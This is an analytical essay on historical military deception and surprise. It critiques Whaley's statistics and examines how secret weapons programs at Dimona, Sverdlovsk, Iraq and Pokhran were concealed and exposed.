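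He counted an operation as a surprise if the victim had not predicted it, and as a deception if the attacker had tried to mislead the victim, whether or not the attempt worked. The table combines his counts with the average losses on each side, which leave out the most extreme tenth of the battles.

| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples | Contrast battles | Total | Enemy losses for each loss by the initiator |
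|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and surprise | 50 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 6.3 |
| Surprise only | 11 | 19 | 0 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Deception only | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 53 | 53 | 1.1 |

Surprise accompanied 75 of the 85 deceptions (88%) and 30 of the 83 operations without deception (36%). Whaley concluded that "the deceiver is almost always successful regardless of the sophistication of his victim". He pointed out that even the British, the most practiced deceivers of the Second World War, kept expecting a German invasion of Britain for more than a year after Hitler had given up the plan.

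Surprise was also associated with much better results for the attacker. Whaley measured surprise by counting how many of five things the victim had misjudged: whether an attack would come, when, where, in what strength and in what style. Of the 59 operations with no surprise, 35 ended in defeat for the attacker and only one far exceeded its commander's expectations. Of the 50 operations in which the victim had misjudged at least three of the five, one ended in defeat and 17 far exceeded expectations.

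### What is wrong with the table

The 36% is close to meaningless because Whaley decided how many battles without surprise or deception to include. If he had included 530 instead of 53, the rate of surprise without deception would have dropped to about 5%, and deception would have looked far more effective. The same choice determines how common deception appears. It occurs in 51% of his 168 operations but would occur in 13% of the larger set.

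Whaley warned in his preface that his groups were not statistical samples and that readers should be very cautious about applying his percentages to other battles. But he also called the near-certain success of deception an "irrefutable conclusion of the historical evidence", which is hard to reconcile with that warning.

The 88% figure is unaffected by the contrast battles, but it depends on Whaley having found failed deceptions as easily as successful ones, which is unlikely. He took his cases from published histories and memoirs, before the British and American governments opened most of their wartime deception files. Planners whose ruses had fooled the enemy had more reason to write about them. A ruse that the enemy never noticed, or noticed and ignored, might not appear in either side's records.

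His search method made this worse. Only six of his cases were already labeled as deceptions, and he had to find the rest. About halfway through, he adopted a rule that whenever a source reported surprise, he would look closely for even faint hints of deception. This was a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but he had less reason to search as hard when nobody had been surprised, and those were the battles where failed deceptions would be.

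Adding 65 missing failed deceptions would lower the success rate from 88% to 50%. That is only about two a year over the 30 years of actual warfare that Whaley counted in the period. Some successful deceptions must also have stayed secret, and including them would raise the rate, but victims of a surprise attack usually investigate it, while few people investigate an attack they saw coming.

Another mistake is to confuse the share of surprises that involved deception with the share of deceptions that produced surprise. Whaley found deception in 75 of 105 surprises, or 71%. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, 400 involve deception and half of those achieve surprise, while 80 of the other 600 do. Deception then appears in 200 of the 280 surprises, which is also 71%, although it works only half the time. It would still be well worth trying in this example, because it raises the chance of surprise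 from 13% to 50%.

The table also records only that deception and surprise occurred together. An attacker might send false radio messages that nobody intercepts and then surprise the enemy because of fog. Whaley would count that as deception with surprise, but by Daniel and colleagues' standard the deception would have failed, because nobody believed the false story. The British belief in a German invasion is similarly ambiguous, because a government that keeps troops on its beaches may simply be careful.

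### The casualty ratios

In the surprise attacks Whaley studied, the enemy lost an average of 14.5 men for each man the initiator lost, compared with 1.7 without surprise. When he removed the extreme cases, the ratios fell to 5.3 and 1.1. Even these lower figures can mislead, because he averaged the ratios of individual battles, and a few mass surrenders can dominate such an average. For example, if losses are equal in nine battles and the enemy loses 50 men for every one in the tenth, the average ratio is 5.9.

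In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley listed very unequal casualties among the clues that surprise or deception had been present. If he used that clue when classifying battles, his finding that losses were lopsided where deception was used is partly circular. He also knew how every battle had ended when he judged how surprised the loser had been. A better design would have one person judge the attacker's plans and another the defender's expectations, without telling either the result, although this would be difficult with battles as well known as Pearl Harbor.

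The contrast battles came disproportionately from the First World War, when attacks on trenches often failed at great cost. Whaley counted 24 land battles from that war among them and only 13 from the Second World War. Some of the advantage he attributed to surprise may therefore reflect the difference between trench warfare and the more mobile fighting that followed. Commanders who planned a deception may also have planned the rest of the operation well.

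### The larger set and its maxims

In 1979 Whaley enlarged his collection to 232 battles in 20 wars, ending with the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. An American deception research program of about 1980 used the enlarged collection to test "maxims", short rules for planners drawn from history, psychology and game theory. One of these, Magruder's principle, was to play on something the enemy already believed. Deceivers had done this in 110 of 131 cases (84%), and surprise was more likely in those cases than in the others.

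The 84% measures what deceivers tried, not how often they succeeded. They may have chosen this approach because they believed in the principle, whether or not it was true. The comparison of surprise rates is better evidence, but it includes only 21 deceptions that went against the enemy's beliefs, so a few doubtful classifications could change the result noticeably.

Those classifications are open to doubt because historians often infer what a general believed from what he did. They may naturally conclude that he was already inclined to believe a false story if he fell for it, and that it did not fit his beliefs if he ignored it. The principle would then appear to hold even if prior belief made no difference. Heuer's laboratory evidence supports the principle independently, and the historical count would not be enough without it.

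Another maxim was that human attention is limited and people tend to overlook small, gradual changes, which planners exploit through conditioning. Whaley's 1969 data allow a rough test of the related cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make observers less responsive. False alerts had preceded 17 of 102 surprise attacks, but only 3 of 61 attacks that came as no surprise. The difference is consistent with the effect, but it rests on only 20 cases with false alerts, and most surprise attacks happened without one.

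Whaley wrote in 2007 that his book had inspired three substantial analyses but no true attempt to replicate it. Two of the three reanalyzed his own enlarged data. Much of the large literature therefore depends on Whaley's judgments about the same battles, though it can look like independent confirmation.

### A random sample

Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus*, a reassessment published in the Journal of Information Warfare, found deception in 30% to 53% of a random sample of 40 historical battles. Earlier estimates were above 80%.

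Whaley's figures show how such a high estimate could arise from the way he selected cases. Of his 68 strategic cases, 57 (84%) involved deception, but he included a case only if it involved deception or surprise, so the figure cannot describe battles in general. Similarly, 82% of his 61 strategic surprises involved deception, but that group excludes every battle where the defender was ready.

Forty battles is a small sample. If 21 of them involved deception, which is the top of the range, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 67%, still below 80%. The result also depends on the list the battles came from and on what counts as deception. Random sampling corrects the bias toward famous battles, but Skeffington may still have missed some deceptions, since a ruse in an obscure battle is less likely to have left a record than one at Normandy.

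The new figure is still the better estimate of how often commanders use deception. It suggests that deception is common but that many commanders do without it. It does not measure how often deception works. Measuring that would require a much larger random sample, because 40 battles yield only 12 to 21 deceptions.

### Findings that hold up better

Whaley also compared operations by how many places the attacker threatened. The defender was surprised about the location of the attack in 26 of 49 operations where the attacker threatened one place, 22 of 30 where he threatened two, 22 of 26 where he threatened three or four, and all seven where he threatened more. Whaley's knowledge of the outcomes could have influenced these judgments too, but the steady increase is harder to attribute to his choice of cases than a simple difference between operations with and without deception would be. One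 would also expect this increase if feints make a defender spread his attention.

About 44% of the operations with a planned date started late, and some were postponed many times. This figure does not depend on judging who was deceived. An analyst who stops trusting a source because an attack did not come on the predicted day may be discarding a good source, and Whaley found that this happened. In at least five of the 17 surprises that followed false alerts, some of the earlier warnings had been correct when sent, and the enemy had then postponed the attack.

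In Whaley's strategic cases of surprise, the victim misjudged the place of the attack about 75% of the time and the date about 73%, but misjudged whether there would be an attack in only 46%. In the rest, the victim expected an attack but was wrong about the details. A defender whose indicators correctly show that an attack is coming may therefore still be badly surprised, as the Germans were in Normandy.

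### Surprise attacks that start wars

Most of Whaley's operations took place in wars that had already begun, when both sides expected to be attacked somewhere. Before a war starts, a government must also judge whether there will be an attack at all, so the rates for battles may not apply.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that victims usually had some warning but that their leaders were slow to believe it or act on it. Whaley also found at least some fairly specific warning in every one of his cases, and thought secrecy alone could explain no more than four of the 61 strategic surprises. He attributed the rest mainly to deception, whereas Betts's argument suggests that hesitation can produce a surprise even when the attacker has deceived nobody. Both explanations often apply, because a false story gives a leader who does not want to mobilize a reason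 to wait.

Early success does not by itself win a war. Wavell Room, a British defense website, quotes Michael Handel's view that deception "acts as a force multiplier", but an attacker who lacks the strength for a long war may gain only a good start from it. Germany and Japan achieved surprise in 1941, as did North Korea in 1950, and none of them won.

Another reason lists of surprise attacks probably exaggerate how often surprise works is that they leave out attacks that were called off. A government may call off its attack when it sees its opponent mobilizing, as Egypt may have done in the spring of 1973. The lists may therefore omit the warnings that did the most good.

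## Weapons programs hidden in civilian institutions, and what gave them away, 1942–1992

A government secretly building nuclear or biological weapons may have to hide laboratories, factories and thousands of employees for years, whereas an attacker needs secrecy only until the attack. Several governments have hidden such programs by giving the work an ordinary civilian explanation. Much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so an outsider can often see the buildings without knowing what they are for.

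### The missing fission papers

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Soviet forces, wrote to Stalin urging him to build an atomic bomb. According to a profile by Scientific Russia, Flerov had noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb.

Flerov had a personal reason to look, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and nobody abroad had responded. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a later remark by the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

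The absence of a sign often proves little, but the disappearance of fission papers was informative because Soviet physicists knew how many to expect. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had cited "numerous recent research papers", most of them foreign, to argue for military work on atomic energy. An American review of January 1940 listed nearly 100 papers on fission published within a year of its discovery. There were also few innocent reasons for the papers to stop. War could delay the mail or move physicists to radar, but that would have reduced the number of papers on other subjects in the same journals too.

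If the war had cut the output of fission papers by nine-tenths, to ten a year, and papers appeared independently of one another, the chance of a year with none would be about 1 in 22,000. But a reader who saw only a quarter of the journals would find none in about 8% of years, so the strength of Flerov's inference from the absence of papers depended on how many journals he had seen.

The lack of published American fission research was stronger evidence of secrecy than of a bomb program. American physicists had begun withholding papers in 1940, mainly to keep them from Germany, before the United States had committed itself to building a weapon. Anyone who inferred a bomb program from the missing papers that year, as Flerov did in 1942, would have been premature. Flerov was right by 1942, but Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb. The Wilson Center Digital Archive credits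 both scientists and intelligence reports with prompting the small program that Stalin started in late 1942 or early 1943.

### The Urals accident in ecology papers

A censor can avoid a noticeable gap in publications by letting papers through with the revealing details removed. Soviet censors did this after September 1957, when a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant in the southern Urals and contaminated a large area downwind. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish.

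Medvedev responded by searching Soviet ecology journals, where he found many papers on how radioactive strontium and cesium moved through lakes, soil, plants and animals. The authors left out the location and wrote as though someone had contaminated the land for an experiment. But they had studied whole lakes and large animals, which implied an area far too big for one. The species pointed to the southern Urals, and one paper named the Chelyabinsk region, presumably because a censor missed it. Some papers also gave the number of years since the contamination, so Medvedev could work out the date.

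Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research center, reviewed the same literature in 1979 and agreed that there had been a major accident. From the mix of radioactive isotopes, they identified the source as waste from reprocessed reactor fuel. They also compared older and newer Soviet maps and found that the names of about 30 small communities had disappeared. The Soviet government confirmed the explosion in 1989.

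The ecologists needed accurate measurements for their science, and a patient reader could use those measurements to reconstruct much of what the censors had removed. But this took about 20 years, which was too long for warning analysts.

### Two cover stories at Dimona

Israel began working toward nuclear weapons in 1955, and in October 1957 France agreed to supply a large reactor for a site near Dimona, in the Negev desert. In *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, Cohen and Burr (2015) argue that Israel hid the project mainly from the United States, which could have pressed France to withdraw. Israel also accepted a small American research reactor at Soreq, which gave it a legitimate nuclear program to show visitors.

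In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor, and American intelligence analysts wrongly assumed he meant the one at Soreq. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American about a sale of heavy water, which reactors like the one at Dimona need, but the memorandum reporting this never got past the middle levels of the State Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission. Washington learned of Dimona in the summer of 1960, after an employee of the company that built the Soreq reactor passed on what an Israeli oil executive had told him.

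That September the American ambassador flew near Dimona in a helicopter, and someone on board asked about the construction. Addy Cohen, an Israeli Treasury official, answered that it was a textile plant. Cohen says he made this up on the spot, helped by a real textile plant nearby. At other times Israeli officials called the site a metallurgical laboratory, a weather installation and part of a new university. The stories contradicted one another, and military attachés' photographs plainly showed a reactor dome.

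France helped Israel conceal the reactor at Dimona. In November 1960 an official of the French atomic energy commission misled an American by saying that the commission was not helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* points out that this was not quite a lie, because the reactor would not generate electricity.

In December Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion admitted that Israel was building a reactor but said it was for peaceful research. This second cover story lasted for years because it fitted almost everything a visitor could see, much as the Soviet claim to be defending Cuba fitted the anti-aircraft missiles there. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes the project as "a secret within a secret". Israel was also building a six-story underground plant to separate plutonium from used reactor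 fuel. Any reactor of this type makes some plutonium, whatever its purpose, but Israel needed the separation plant to use the plutonium in bombs.

A joint intelligence committee in Washington had reported on December 2, 1960, that the project included such a plant. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call this the only known American report to say so unequivocally. Later reports treated the question as open, and nobody has explained why.

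### What American visitors could learn

American scientists visited Dimona from 1961 to 1969. Cohen and Burr count eight visits, while Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), which reproduces an earlier document collection by the same historians, mentions nine teams. The staff spent weeks before each visit hiding the underground plant and camouflaging other equipment.

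For the 1965 visit, Washington asked for two full days, all the operating records and the right to make its own measurements. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol refused, saying the Americans were guests, not inspectors, and allowed them one day. The team still thought it had seen enough to judge the site. It found no sign that a weapons program was near, and described a research center without an approved budget and in disarray, though the disarray may have been part of the deception.

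Israel completed the separation plant by 1965 and was producing weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. In April 1967 another team reported flatly that no such plant existed or was under construction. By the eve of the June war, Israel had assembled its first nuclear devices.

The 1967 team's failure to find a plant should have reassured Washington very little. If an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden plant exists, and a one-day guided tour has a 10% chance of finding it if it does, a report that the team found nothing should lower the estimate only to 47%. The team's confidence would have made sense only if its visit had been very likely to uncover a hidden plant. With a 90% chance of success, finding nothing would have lowered the estimate to 9%.

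Israel's separation plant had been in the plans from the beginning, but American analysts assumed that Israel would first have to decide to build one and would then need about two years to finish it. Yearly visits therefore seemed frequent enough.

Some Americans were suspicious, but sometimes of the wrong things. When Eshkol asked to postpone the 1965 visit until after Israel's elections, officials called his reason flimsy and feared he wanted time to build the plant. Cohen and Burr conclude that he really was worried about the elections. Robert Webber, the science attaché at the American embassy, suspected a deception operation, though he seems not to have known about the plant either. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the embassy that Israel had finished the plant or soon would, and could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. The State Department's intelligence bureau recommended that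 the next team investigate, but it is unclear whether the team saw that advice.

Eshkol wanted the Americans to believe that Dimona was peaceful, but he wanted Egypt to worry that it was not. President Johnson proposed to reassure Egypt's leader with the visitors' findings, not knowing that they repeated the Israeli cover story. Eshkol resisted for months because he thought Egypt's uncertainty deterred an attack.

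US officials may not have wanted to know more. Dino Brugioni, a CIA photo interpreter, recalled that President Eisenhower saw U-2 photographs of the excavations at Dimona in 1958 and did not react. The official post-mortem blamed lost reports and poor follow-up, which is enough to explain why the Americans discovered the reactor late. It is harder to explain why they accepted such restricted visits unless they preferred to avoid a confrontation. The underground plant became public knowledge only in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former employee, described it to a British newspaper.

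### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but allows work on vaccines and other protection. Within a few years the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed medicines and vaccines, and did produce some. Frontline describes it as the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons program. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy chief, later said it employed about 30,000 people. The military also ran its own laboratories, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million.

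In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials said they had eaten or handled contaminated meat. This was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city were dying of it. The authorities put up posters warning about uninspected meat and burned any they found at highway checkpoints.

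American agencies believed that spores had escaped from the laboratory. In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States to defend the official account and reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues thought the physicians' explanation was plausible but wanted more evidence.

Biopreparat's cover failed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and said that his institute and others like it were developing weapons. A satellite photograph could not have shown this, since the buildings and equipment suited both civilian research and weapons work. The outbreak had directed suspicion at one military laboratory, but Pasechnik could describe a network of institutes that outsiders had mostly taken for ordinary medical research. British and American officials used his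 account to press the Soviet leadership for visits, which began in 1991.

### Tracing the victims to a plume

Meselson went to Sverdlovsk in 1992 with a team that included Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist who directed the interviews. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families, along with gravestones, interviews and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.

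Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked out where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of them fell within a narrow zone about four kilometers long, running from the laboratory at Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five of those 60 lived and worked elsewhere but had attended reserve training at an army base inside the zone, next to the laboratory, starting on Monday, April 2. Six villages where animals had died lay on the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away.

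Weather records identified the date as April 2, when the wind blew along this line for most of the day. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of wind readings showed the wind blowing in that direction. Contaminated meat could not easily explain a strip of cases that matched one day's wind, because it might have made people ill in many parts of the city.

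A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close to the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud gets wider as it gets thinner. In their model, the dose at the center of the plume fell 40-fold between 300 meters and three kilometers from the source, but the total dose across its width fell only fourfold. The plume therefore exposed more people farther away, each to a smaller dose.

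The plume showed where the spores came from but not what the laboratory was doing with them. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and almost a gram had escaped. Officials at the site said they had been working on an anthrax vaccine, which the treaty allowed, and such a small amount could have come from defensive research. Insiders revealed what the work was for. Alibek told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, and he described the weapons program they worked for. Researchers later used the pathologists' specimens to reconstruct the bacterium's genome, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen, NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome Autopsy Specimens*.

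### Iraq's obsolete machines

Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha. Its weapons program had the civilian-sounding code name Petrochemical 3, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*.

A bomb can use uranium only if most of it is the rare isotope uranium-235. The Iraqis chose to enrich their uranium mainly with calutrons, which shoot uranium ions through a magnetic field. The lighter ions curve more sharply, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had used calutrons to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them as slow and inefficient. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts therefore ruled out calutrons.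 Most experts looked for signs of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed.

The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* says that intelligence agencies also assumed they could detect calutrons early because the machines were so large and used so much power. But many factories are also large, and an analyst who had ruled out calutrons had little reason to look for them in an industrial plant that used a lot of electricity.

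Iraq's use of calutrons also made its purchases abroad a weaker indicator. Export controls concentrated on advanced equipment such as centrifuge parts, while the design of calutrons was in published books. The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that Iraq had followed the method most fully described in the scientific literature. Iraq probably chose it because its scientists could make it work, but the choice also helped the program avoid the indicators that foreigners were watching. The analysts were partly right about centrifuges, since Iraq was working on those too, with European technology.

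The 1991 Gulf War gave the UN the right to inspect Iraq. The first IAEA team left for Baghdad in mid-May and visited sites Iraq had declared. Then an Iraqi engineer defected and told American officials that much of the nuclear program had survived the bombing, including a large set of calutrons. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired into the air. In July, Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment program.

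In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) estimated that the program had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion. They thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors still did not have the whole story, and major revelations followed in 1995 after General Hussein Kamel defected, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*.

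### What exposed each program

| Activity | Innocent explanation | What exposed it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor | Textile plant, then peaceful research | A contractor's tip and photographs | 5 years from Israel's decision |
| Biopreparat | Medicines and vaccines | A defector | 15 years |
| Sverdlovsk laboratory | Bad meat, vaccine research | An accident, then interviews, autopsies and wind data | 15 years from the outbreak to the study |
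| Iraq's calutrons | Ordinary industry | A defector, then inspectors | Up to 10 years |
| Urals accident | Ecological experiments | Published papers and maps | 20 years |

People who had worked in the programs were the most useful sources because they knew what the equipment was for, but their accounts were also the hardest to verify. The Israelis who talked in 1967 were largely right, but a defector invented a story that helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The calutron report was more valuable because inspectors could check it on site.

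Accidents, samples and papers are harder to fake, but they usually show only what happened at one place and time. Foreign purchases were less effective at exposing programs. The Norwegian sale was an excellent clue to Dimona, but American officials mislaid it. According to Cohen and Burr, the post-mortem found that officials could have understood the project at least a year earlier from information they already had.

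### Why dual use weakens the indicators

Dual-use equipment may be easy to see without being strong evidence of a weapons program, because civilian institutes use it too. Suppose fermenters and sealed laboratories appear in every germ weapons program and in 80% of comparable civilian institutes. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, so seeing them raises a 5% chance of a weapons program to only about 6%. Adding similar indicators doesn't help much, because a vaccine institute is likely to have most of the other equipment too.

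A state that hides a weapons program in a civilian institution can concentrate on concealing the few parts that have no good civilian explanation. Israel could show its reactor to foreigners as long as it hid the separation plant. It could also have hidden how it ran the reactor, since frequent fuel changes suggest an effort to make weapons-grade plutonium. Washington therefore had more to gain from the operating records and independent measurements it requested than from a second day of touring.

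Analysts can also check whether the rest of a government's behavior fits its civilian explanation. State Department officials noted in 1965 that Israel would not discuss where it bought uranium, that it was developing a nuclear-capable missile with France, and that its leaders talked about nuclear weapons. Ben-Gurion had told the American ambassador that the Negev needed electricity, then conceded that the reactor would not produce any. This evidence fit poorly with a civilian research center, though it did not prove that Israel was building a bomb.

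### Programs that nobody found

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) reports that the older IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed weapons programs at undeclared ones, though each program ended or came to light before it produced a bomb. Iraq's near success led governments to strengthen the system. According to Baker, the strongest version, which makes it easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious sites, has had no known major failure.

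This is encouraging, but the strongest systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there were four, a system that missed three violations in ten would still have had about a one-in-four chance of catching them all. The count also leaves out any program that escaped detection, so a system with a perfect known record may still have missed violations. Israel built the bomb but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it falls outside the comparison.

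South Africa shows how much the historical record can depend on whether a government later discloses its program. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and announced in 1993 that it had built them. Other countries had long suspected a program, but without the announcement they might never have learned how many weapons there had been. A smaller program that a government abandoned without announcing it might have left nothing to find, so a count of known programs may be too low, as may any count of undeclared compute.

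Nuclear programs are among the easier ones to detect because they need unusual materials and usually large plants, whereas a biological program can do much of its work in ordinary laboratories. Biopreparat was enormous, but outsiders took about 15 years to learn what it was doing, and they learned it mainly because one of its directors defected.

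## India's nuclear tests, 1998

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 at Pokhran, a military range in the Rajasthan desert. By the 1990s other governments knew India could build a bomb and where it would probably test next, so the main thing left to hide was the timing. American satellites caught India preparing a test in 1995. In 1998 India set off three devices on May 11 and announced two more on May 13. *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (Gertz, 1998) quotes an American official as saying, "We had zero warning." Pakistan tested its own bombs on May 28.

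### Washington shows its evidence, 1995

In 1995 Prime Minister Narasimha Rao authorized his scientists to prepare a nuclear test. Burr (2013), introducing declassified American documents on the episode, shows how hard the satellite photographs were to read. The evidence was described in one message as "clear as mud". Analysts tracked a pile of earth for filling the shaft, "lotsa trucks and folks" (as one e-mail put it), and cables that seemed to change shape between pictures. The cables may have looked different only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle.

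The State Department acted anyway, telling its embassy on December 10 to express "grave concerns". Within days Ambassador Frank Wisner showed Rao's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire. American officials had wanted to avoid publicity, but the *New York Times* reported the preparations on December 15. By late January the State Department's intelligence bureau thought a test unlikely, writing that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorizing them to finish.

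The protest may not have been what stopped the test. Burr thinks Rao was not going to go ahead with it anyway, partly because he had mixed feelings about nuclear weapons. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who later investigated the 1998 failure for the CIA, believed American pressure had probably averted a test. He conceded that the disclosures had given India "some insights" into what to cover up, according to a transcript the CIA (1998) published.

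### What the engineers did differently

Some of the concealment began before the 1995 protest. According to an engineer's account in Swarajya, an Indian magazine, the army wanted sites for test shafts in the early 1980s to be near sand dunes, where it could hide the excavated earth from satellites. Suman (2018), in *Pokhran II*, cites K. Santhanam, who directed the 1998 site preparations, as saying that India used two deep shafts from 1981–82 and three dry wells that villagers had abandoned. Chand (2020), in *SHAKTI 98*, a memoir by a signals officer who arranged the communications, counts three old shafts. Either way, the army had finished much of the deep digging long before the 1998 tests.

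Colonel Gopal Kaushik commanded the regiment that prepared the site. In an *Economic Times* interview that Dewangan (2018) reposted, he said his men worked at night and put their equipment back in place before the satellites returned in the morning. They played cricket to make the site look routine. Groundwater had collected in one old shaft. Pumping it onto the sand would have left a dark patch, so they buried pipes to carry it to the dunes.

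Filling the shafts was harder to hide because it took so long. Kaushik's men needed about 6,000 sandbags. In an experiment in January 1998, they found that lowering each one in a cage took a minute, or about five days of nonstop work for them all. By his account, satellites had picked up half a day's work in 1995–96. To speed up the work, he and a subordinate barricaded the bomb chamber with six metal pipes full of sand, so that the soldiers could drop the filling from the top.

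The visiting scientists wore army uniforms and used false names. IANS's *Games bomb makers played to keep the tests a top secret* reports that when Santhanam addressed A.P.J. Abdul Kalam, the head of defense research, as "Colonel Prithviraj", Kalam stared at him blankly.

Several of these measures match the signs that American analysts had followed in 1995. The table also draws on Nuclear Weapon Archive's detailed chronology, *India is now a nuclear weapons state*.

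| Sign in the 1995 photographs | Countermeasure in 1998 | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cables at the shafts | Engineers buried them and replaced the vegetation | Nuclear Weapon Archive |
| Trucks and crowds | Machines returned to their places by dawn, and scientists dressed as soldiers | Kaushik, Chand |
| Piles of earth | Soldiers shaped the sand into dunes | Nuclear Weapon Archive, Chand |

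The Indians may not have learned all of this from Wisner. American analysts discussed the cables in secret e-mails, and engineers who knew that satellites were overhead could have guessed what to hide. But the Indians did learn from the protest that their earlier precautions had not been good enough.

### Satellite gaps, sandstorms and a missile range

Amateurs had tracked American spy satellites for decades, so India could have known when they would pass. In *India evaded sypsats?*, Thomson (1998) calculated when five of them could see Pokhran and found gaps in coverage of three to seven hours, usually two a day. The May 11 test fell inside a gap, but this is weak evidence that India chose the time for that reason. The gaps covered about 10 of that day's 24 hours, so a test at a random hour had about a 40% chance of falling in one. Seismometers would also detect a large explosion whether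 or not a satellite saw it.

According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, on the night before the test engineers sealed the first shaft at 8:30 p.m., then worked until 4 a.m. lowering the largest device into the second shaft and sealing it. Thomson's table, converted to Indian time, lists five satellite passes during those hours, each lasting 11 to 17 minutes. The engineers could have stopped for each pass, but they could not have finished the whole job between two passes.

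The chronology suggests that India simply tested as soon as its scientists were ready and its president was home. On April 9 the new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, asked how soon the scientists could test, and Kalam answered that they needed 30 days. The president, who did not know about the plan, was due to be abroad until May 10, and a test during his trip would have embarrassed him, so the scientists proposed May 11. According to the Associated Press, however, George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told lawmakers that India had deliberately chosen the sandstorm season.

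The claim that India staged a decoy at its Chandipur missile range, across the country from Pokhran, has even less support. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, gives the fullest version. India was preparing to test a short-range anti-aircraft missile at Chandipur and supposedly brought in extra equipment to make it look like a test of the much longer-range Agni, so that American satellites would watch Chandipur and neglect Pokhran. Clark relies on press reports from May 1998 and, for some other details, on an article about *Parmanu*, a 2018 feature film about the tests. Jeremiah, who had access to the secret evidence, said he "wouldn't give too much credence" to the story.

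India may still have moved the equipment, but there is no good evidence that this drew the satellites away, and they photographed Pokhran in the final hours. Chand also calls the film "nearly factual", which is a reason for caution about details found only in accounts written after its release.

### Reassurances from people who may not have known

The secrecy around the decision is better established. Prasannan, in *Secret?*, writes that fewer than 20 people knew. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, even the defense minister was not among the few who took part in nuclear decisions. Chand writes that the local corps commander learned the timing only in the second week of May.

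Indian officials kept reassuring the Americans. On April 14, five days after Vajpayee had told the scientists to set a date, Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, raised the subject in New Delhi. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998), a report for Congress, says Indian leaders replied that they were unlikely to act hastily and were reviewing their whole security policy. The State Department counted 20 high-level contacts and accused India of "a campaign of duplicity".

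Some of the officials who gave these reassurances may have believed them. Jeremiah said there was evidence that not all of India's leaders knew of the plan. Moscow had likewise passed false reassurances through an uninformed ambassador in 1962. When a reporter asked whether India had practiced deception, Jeremiah said only that it had "an effective denial activity". But the reassurances were false, and some of the people behind them knew it. They were also easy to believe, in line with Magruder's principle, because Washington already expected India not to test.

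### The evidence nobody used

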